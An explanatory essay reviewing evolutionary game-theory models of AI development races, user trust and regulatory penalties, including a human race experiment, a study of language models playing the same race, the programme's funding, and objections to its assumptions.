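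Once users can check for themselves, adoption no longer shows trust, because a user who always checks may adopt in every round without ever trusting the developer. Infrequent checking is not enough to identify trust either, because users who have learned to distrust the developer also check less. An observer also has to know whether the user is still using the system.

This kind of trust can be seen in real users. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. These users are judging the agent's work, though, and can learn little from it about how carefully the developer tested the agent.

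In the table, a user who learns to trust never does worse than one who always checks, and does better when the developer is safe. This is partly because developers in this model are either always safe or always unsafe. Han and colleagues had included a player who cooperates until it has won its partner's trust and then cheats. This model has no such developer, so a user who has checked for three rounds runs no risk by checking less often.

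### Penalties and affordable checks

Even a small share of users who check can make safe development more profitable than unsafe development. A sale is worth 4 to a developer, safety costs 0.5, and in one set of simulations the penalty for unsafe work was only 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from each user willing to adopt. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who always adopts, but an average of only 0.39 from one who checks, because it loses that customer after the first round. If nobody refuses outright, safe development earns more once about 11% of users check.

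But when all developers are safe, checking is a pure expense, and users drift towards blind adoption just as they stopped paying for news. The penalty is then the only thing that keeps developers safe. Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run regimes in which all users behave alike and all developers behave alike:

| Regime | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Unsafe systems, no adoption | Unsafe systems harm their users |
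| Unsafe systems, wide adoption | Unsafe systems still benefit their users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Safe systems, wide adoption | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

If unsafe systems harm users, the first regime is stable however large the penalty, because only adopted systems are penalised, so a market can get stuck there even under strict rules. Checks that take little effort help a market avoid this, since a user can try a system and drop it after one bad round. The strategies of learned trust and distrust affect which regime a market reaches, but not which regimes are possible.

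With the penalty at 0.1, far below the cost of safety, the results depended on the cost of checking. When checking cost little or nothing, developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5, the market cycled between safe and unsafe development, and at 1 it collapsed into unsafe development and no adoption. Players that learned by trial and error instead of copying one another kept cooperating at higher costs, because their random experiments kept some checkers in the population. In most settings, their cooperation had also collapsed by the time the cost reached 2.

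Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe adoption needs both a penalty greater than the cost of safety and checks that users can afford. The evidence for the penalty is stronger. The condition for the safe regime does not depend on the cost of checking, and in finite populations a penalty of 1, twice the cost of safety, made blind adoption of safe systems the dominant outcome even when checks were expensive. Affordable checks matter most when penalties are weak or the market starts in a bad state. Transparency rules, published audits and independent evaluations could make checks more affordable.

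The penalty is idealised. It falls on every unsafe developer whose system a user adopts, whether or not anyone checks, and no regulator has to be paid to impose it. If enforcement caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to be more than twice the cost of safety. The model also excludes by assumption a problem found in the 2024 model, where regulators easily lose their reason to enforce anything once developers behave well.

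Checking by users, however easy it becomes, also does not prevent unsafe systems that benefit their users but harm other people. Only the penalty can make developers build such systems safely.

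## Tests of the race model and its reception in AI governance

The race model predicts that whether safety spreads or dies out depends mainly on how risky it is to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in such a race and varied the risk.

### The race with people

The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. Each race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

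The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The three caps, 10%, 60% and 90%, correspond to the three zones of the race model. Two players who are always safe earn 59 points each on average, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 before setbacks, so mutual safety earns more once the cap exceeds about 13%. If these were the only strategies, copying would favour safety above a cap of about 66%. Players should therefore be unsafe at 10% and safe at 90%. At 60% they should also be unsafe, even though both would earn more if both were safe.

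Participants behaved almost identically at the 60% and 90% caps, making unsafe choices 55.8% and 56.4% of the time. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onwards. The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction that people would be safer at 90%. Nor did they support the prediction that people's appetite for risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, would influence how often they were unsafe in the race.

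The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing how the first participants behaved, and found that 64.0% of play under it was unsafe. The difference from the other two groups was statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that accounted for the pairing of players and for their backgrounds. One figure caption reverses the direction of this difference. Backgrounds differed considerably, as 69% of participants in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

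A regulator who relied on the zones would have expected players at the 90% cap to play safely without any rules, but more than half of their choices were unsafe. This counts against using the zones to predict how newcomers behave. It is weaker evidence about long-run behaviour, because each participant played only one race and could not learn which strategies earned more and copy them.

The cap also overstates the danger of being unsafe only once. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe. A developer who is unsafe in one round wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, even at the 90% cap, and earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. The zones come from comparing developers who are always safe with those who are always unsafe, so they may mislead when a developer can take one shortcut at the right moment.

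### Rivals and position

The results did not support their main predictions, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. A regression that gave each pair its own baseline, and was closer to the registered plan, found a weaker link that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

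The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, the player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, with p = 0.048 in one version of the regression and 0.113 in another that left out first-round choices. But after a player's own unsafe move, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to stay unsafe than players who were behind. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. It also did not test the transparency, monitoring and safety commitments that Fernández Domingos and Han suggest as remedies.

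They then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The model fit the data best when players often experimented at random and imitated others only weakly (β = 0.01). At that value, a player who sees another earn 50 points more copies that player only 62% of the time. Since they chose these settings to fit the results, the match shows that such a model can describe the behaviour, but it is not an independent test of the theory.

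Participants saw every move their rival made, whereas companies often learn about one another from the news. If developers do follow their rivals, a report that one company is cutting corners might lead others to do the same. The media model of March 2025 cannot show this effect because its developers have no rivals.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race. Han and Fernández Domingos are co-authors, so the study extends their experiment and is not an independent check on it. It compared 60 player records from each language model with 340 from people.

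Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The table compares people and five of the language models with the four-strategy evolutionary model, run with strong imitation. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
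|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of these players shows the sharp drop in unsafe play that the evolutionary model predicts between 60% and 90%. The Gemini models responded to risk, but gradually. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, played unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest cap and in almost none at the highest. Its average unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was also nearly always safe at 60%. If so, its choices were close to those that earn a pair of players the most at each cap, and it avoided the dilemma that copying creates.

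Averages can also hide how varied a group is. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to group the records by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. The human records included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into one of two. Many copies of one language model are therefore a poor substitute for a population of different developers. This is also a problem for the group's 2025 simulations, in which a single language model played every role.

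Instructions about risk had a much larger effect on the language models' play than attitudes to risk had on people's. Telling a model that its company's executive was risk-seeking rather than cautious raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's choices in a gambling task were almost uncorrelated with their unsafe play (r = −0.015).

Pham and colleagues also tested comprehension of the game by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that was not one of the seven. Its answers were correct 97.4% of the time when it had to recall the rules, but only 22.2% of the time when it had to work out how a move changed the state of the race and 16.7% when it had to calculate expected payoffs. The audit did not cover larger or newer models, which may do much better.

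In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time. The race model predicts that more competitors make safety harder to sustain, but neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these runs do not isolate the effect of competition.

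### Funding, citations and policy use

The Future of Life Institute has supported the programme from the start. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Han applied to the institute together with Pereira and Lenaerts. The institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) lists a grant of $224,747 to Han, and Teesside University dates the project from November 2018 to July 2021. The project summary promised incentives that would secure safety "without undue restrictions that would slow down development", so over-regulation was already a concern.

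A second grant, from May 2023, paid for research with human participants. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* presents these experiments as a way to validate the theory and make later models more realistic. The institute then paid for the 2025 workshop that produced the media model. Han also has funding from EPSRC, a British public research funder. The institute's grants show that a campaigning organisation thought the questions worth studying, but not that it acted on the answers.

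Some of the programme's visibility comes from papers that its members helped to write. Han and many others co-wrote a 2025 report on multi-agent risks, led by Lewis Hammond. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for societies of people and machines, and one of its six parts covers AI development and regulation. Such papers can bring the models to new readers, but they are weak evidence of demand from outside the programme.

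*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), an example from outside Han's group, describes a village with two genies that represent two kinds of AI system. One seeks approval and makes people feel that it has granted their wishes. The other first weighs the harm to the village and may refuse. Villagers compare experiences and may switch genies, following the same kind of imitation rule that Han's group uses.

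Lewis-Sandy finds that the careful genie can win if villagers pay enough attention to one another's experience and enough of them have already switched. It can also take over while doing damage, if its measure of harm differs from what the villagers value. Once everyone uses it, nobody has another genie to compare it with, and the model includes no way to reverse the takeover. In the group's own models, users also stop checking when all seems well, but the market can sometimes recover.

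The paper cites five of the group's studies, including the race model and the 2024 model of users and regulators. It cites them mainly to distinguish its own question from theirs, since it focuses on competition between AI systems rather than on the regulator. This is real engagement by another modeller, but the paper does not test or reuse the race model.

None of this shows that a government, regulator or think tank has relied on the models. The group has tried to reach such readers through Han's brief for non-specialists and an article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The social-physics paper cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but that citation is not evidence that policymakers have used the group's models.

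The media paper in particular has had little visible influence on this later work. Lewis-Sandy does not cite it, even though Lewis-Sandy's model depends on how news about AI systems spreads among users, and neither do Fernández Domingos and Han or Pham and colleagues. The social-physics agenda lists firms, users and regulators as the parties to model and treats the effect of public scandals on developers as an open question.

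### Objections to the race models

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race may itself encourage racing and make cooperation on safety harder. The group's work describes the incentive to race without endorsing it, and its advice is mostly about how to weaken that incentive, but the description could still have this effect on companies and governments that read it.

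The experiment with people does not show whether race talk changes behaviour, because its instructions told every participant that they were in a race for technological supremacy, and no group played the same game under a neutral description. Pham and colleagues varied the story while keeping the rules fixed in tests with the small Qwen model. Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33% depending on the story, with none under a story about technology. But the model failed the comprehension test that went with these runs, so the result shows that the model is sensitive to wording and shows little about how race talk affects people who understand the stakes.

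Another objection, which Han and colleagues concede in the social-physics paper, is that existing models focus largely on arms races and winner-takes-all contests. AI companies may instead coexist, with open and proprietary systems serving different customers, or they may cooperate on safety tests and share exceptional profits. Han and colleagues still defend a separate kind of model for AI, arguing that successful developers often gain a large advantage over rivals and face more individual risks, whereas climate change threatens everyone together.

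The assumption about the prize matters a great deal to the results. Suppose that in a short race the loser keeps a share L of the prize. The top of the dilemma zone then falls from 1 − 1/(3s) to

1 − (1 + 2Ls) / (s(3 − 2L)).

With s = 1.5, giving the loser a quarter of the prize lowers the upper limit of the dilemma zone from a disaster risk of 0.78 to 0.53. At 40% the zone disappears, because a safe developer no longer loses everything when it meets an unsafe one. The case for penalties in that zone is therefore strongest in markets where second place is worth very little, and applying it to a given AI market requires evidence that this is true there.

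Han and colleagues also argue that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. This would help justify models in which unsafe developers suffer the consequences of their own failures. But it is doubtful as a general rule, because the people shown in Grok's images were neither its developers nor its immediate users.

The models also rely mostly on numbers that nobody has measured. The media model's simulations use a range of values for the reputation that commentators stand to gain or lose and for the speed gained by skipping safety work. The 2026 experiment does not supply these measurements, because the researchers chose the speeds, prizes and risks themselves.

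The group replies that data on a new technology are scarce and that policy cannot wait for them. This is a good reason to look for rules that work across a wide range of parameter values, such as penalties only for broken pledges, but a weaker defence of more exact claims. Han writes on the Future of Life Institute's *The Anh Han* page that the modelling informs what level of risk is acceptable without over-regulation. To set that level for a real technology, a regulator would need to estimate how much speed developers gain by being unsafe and how much harm falls on everyone else.
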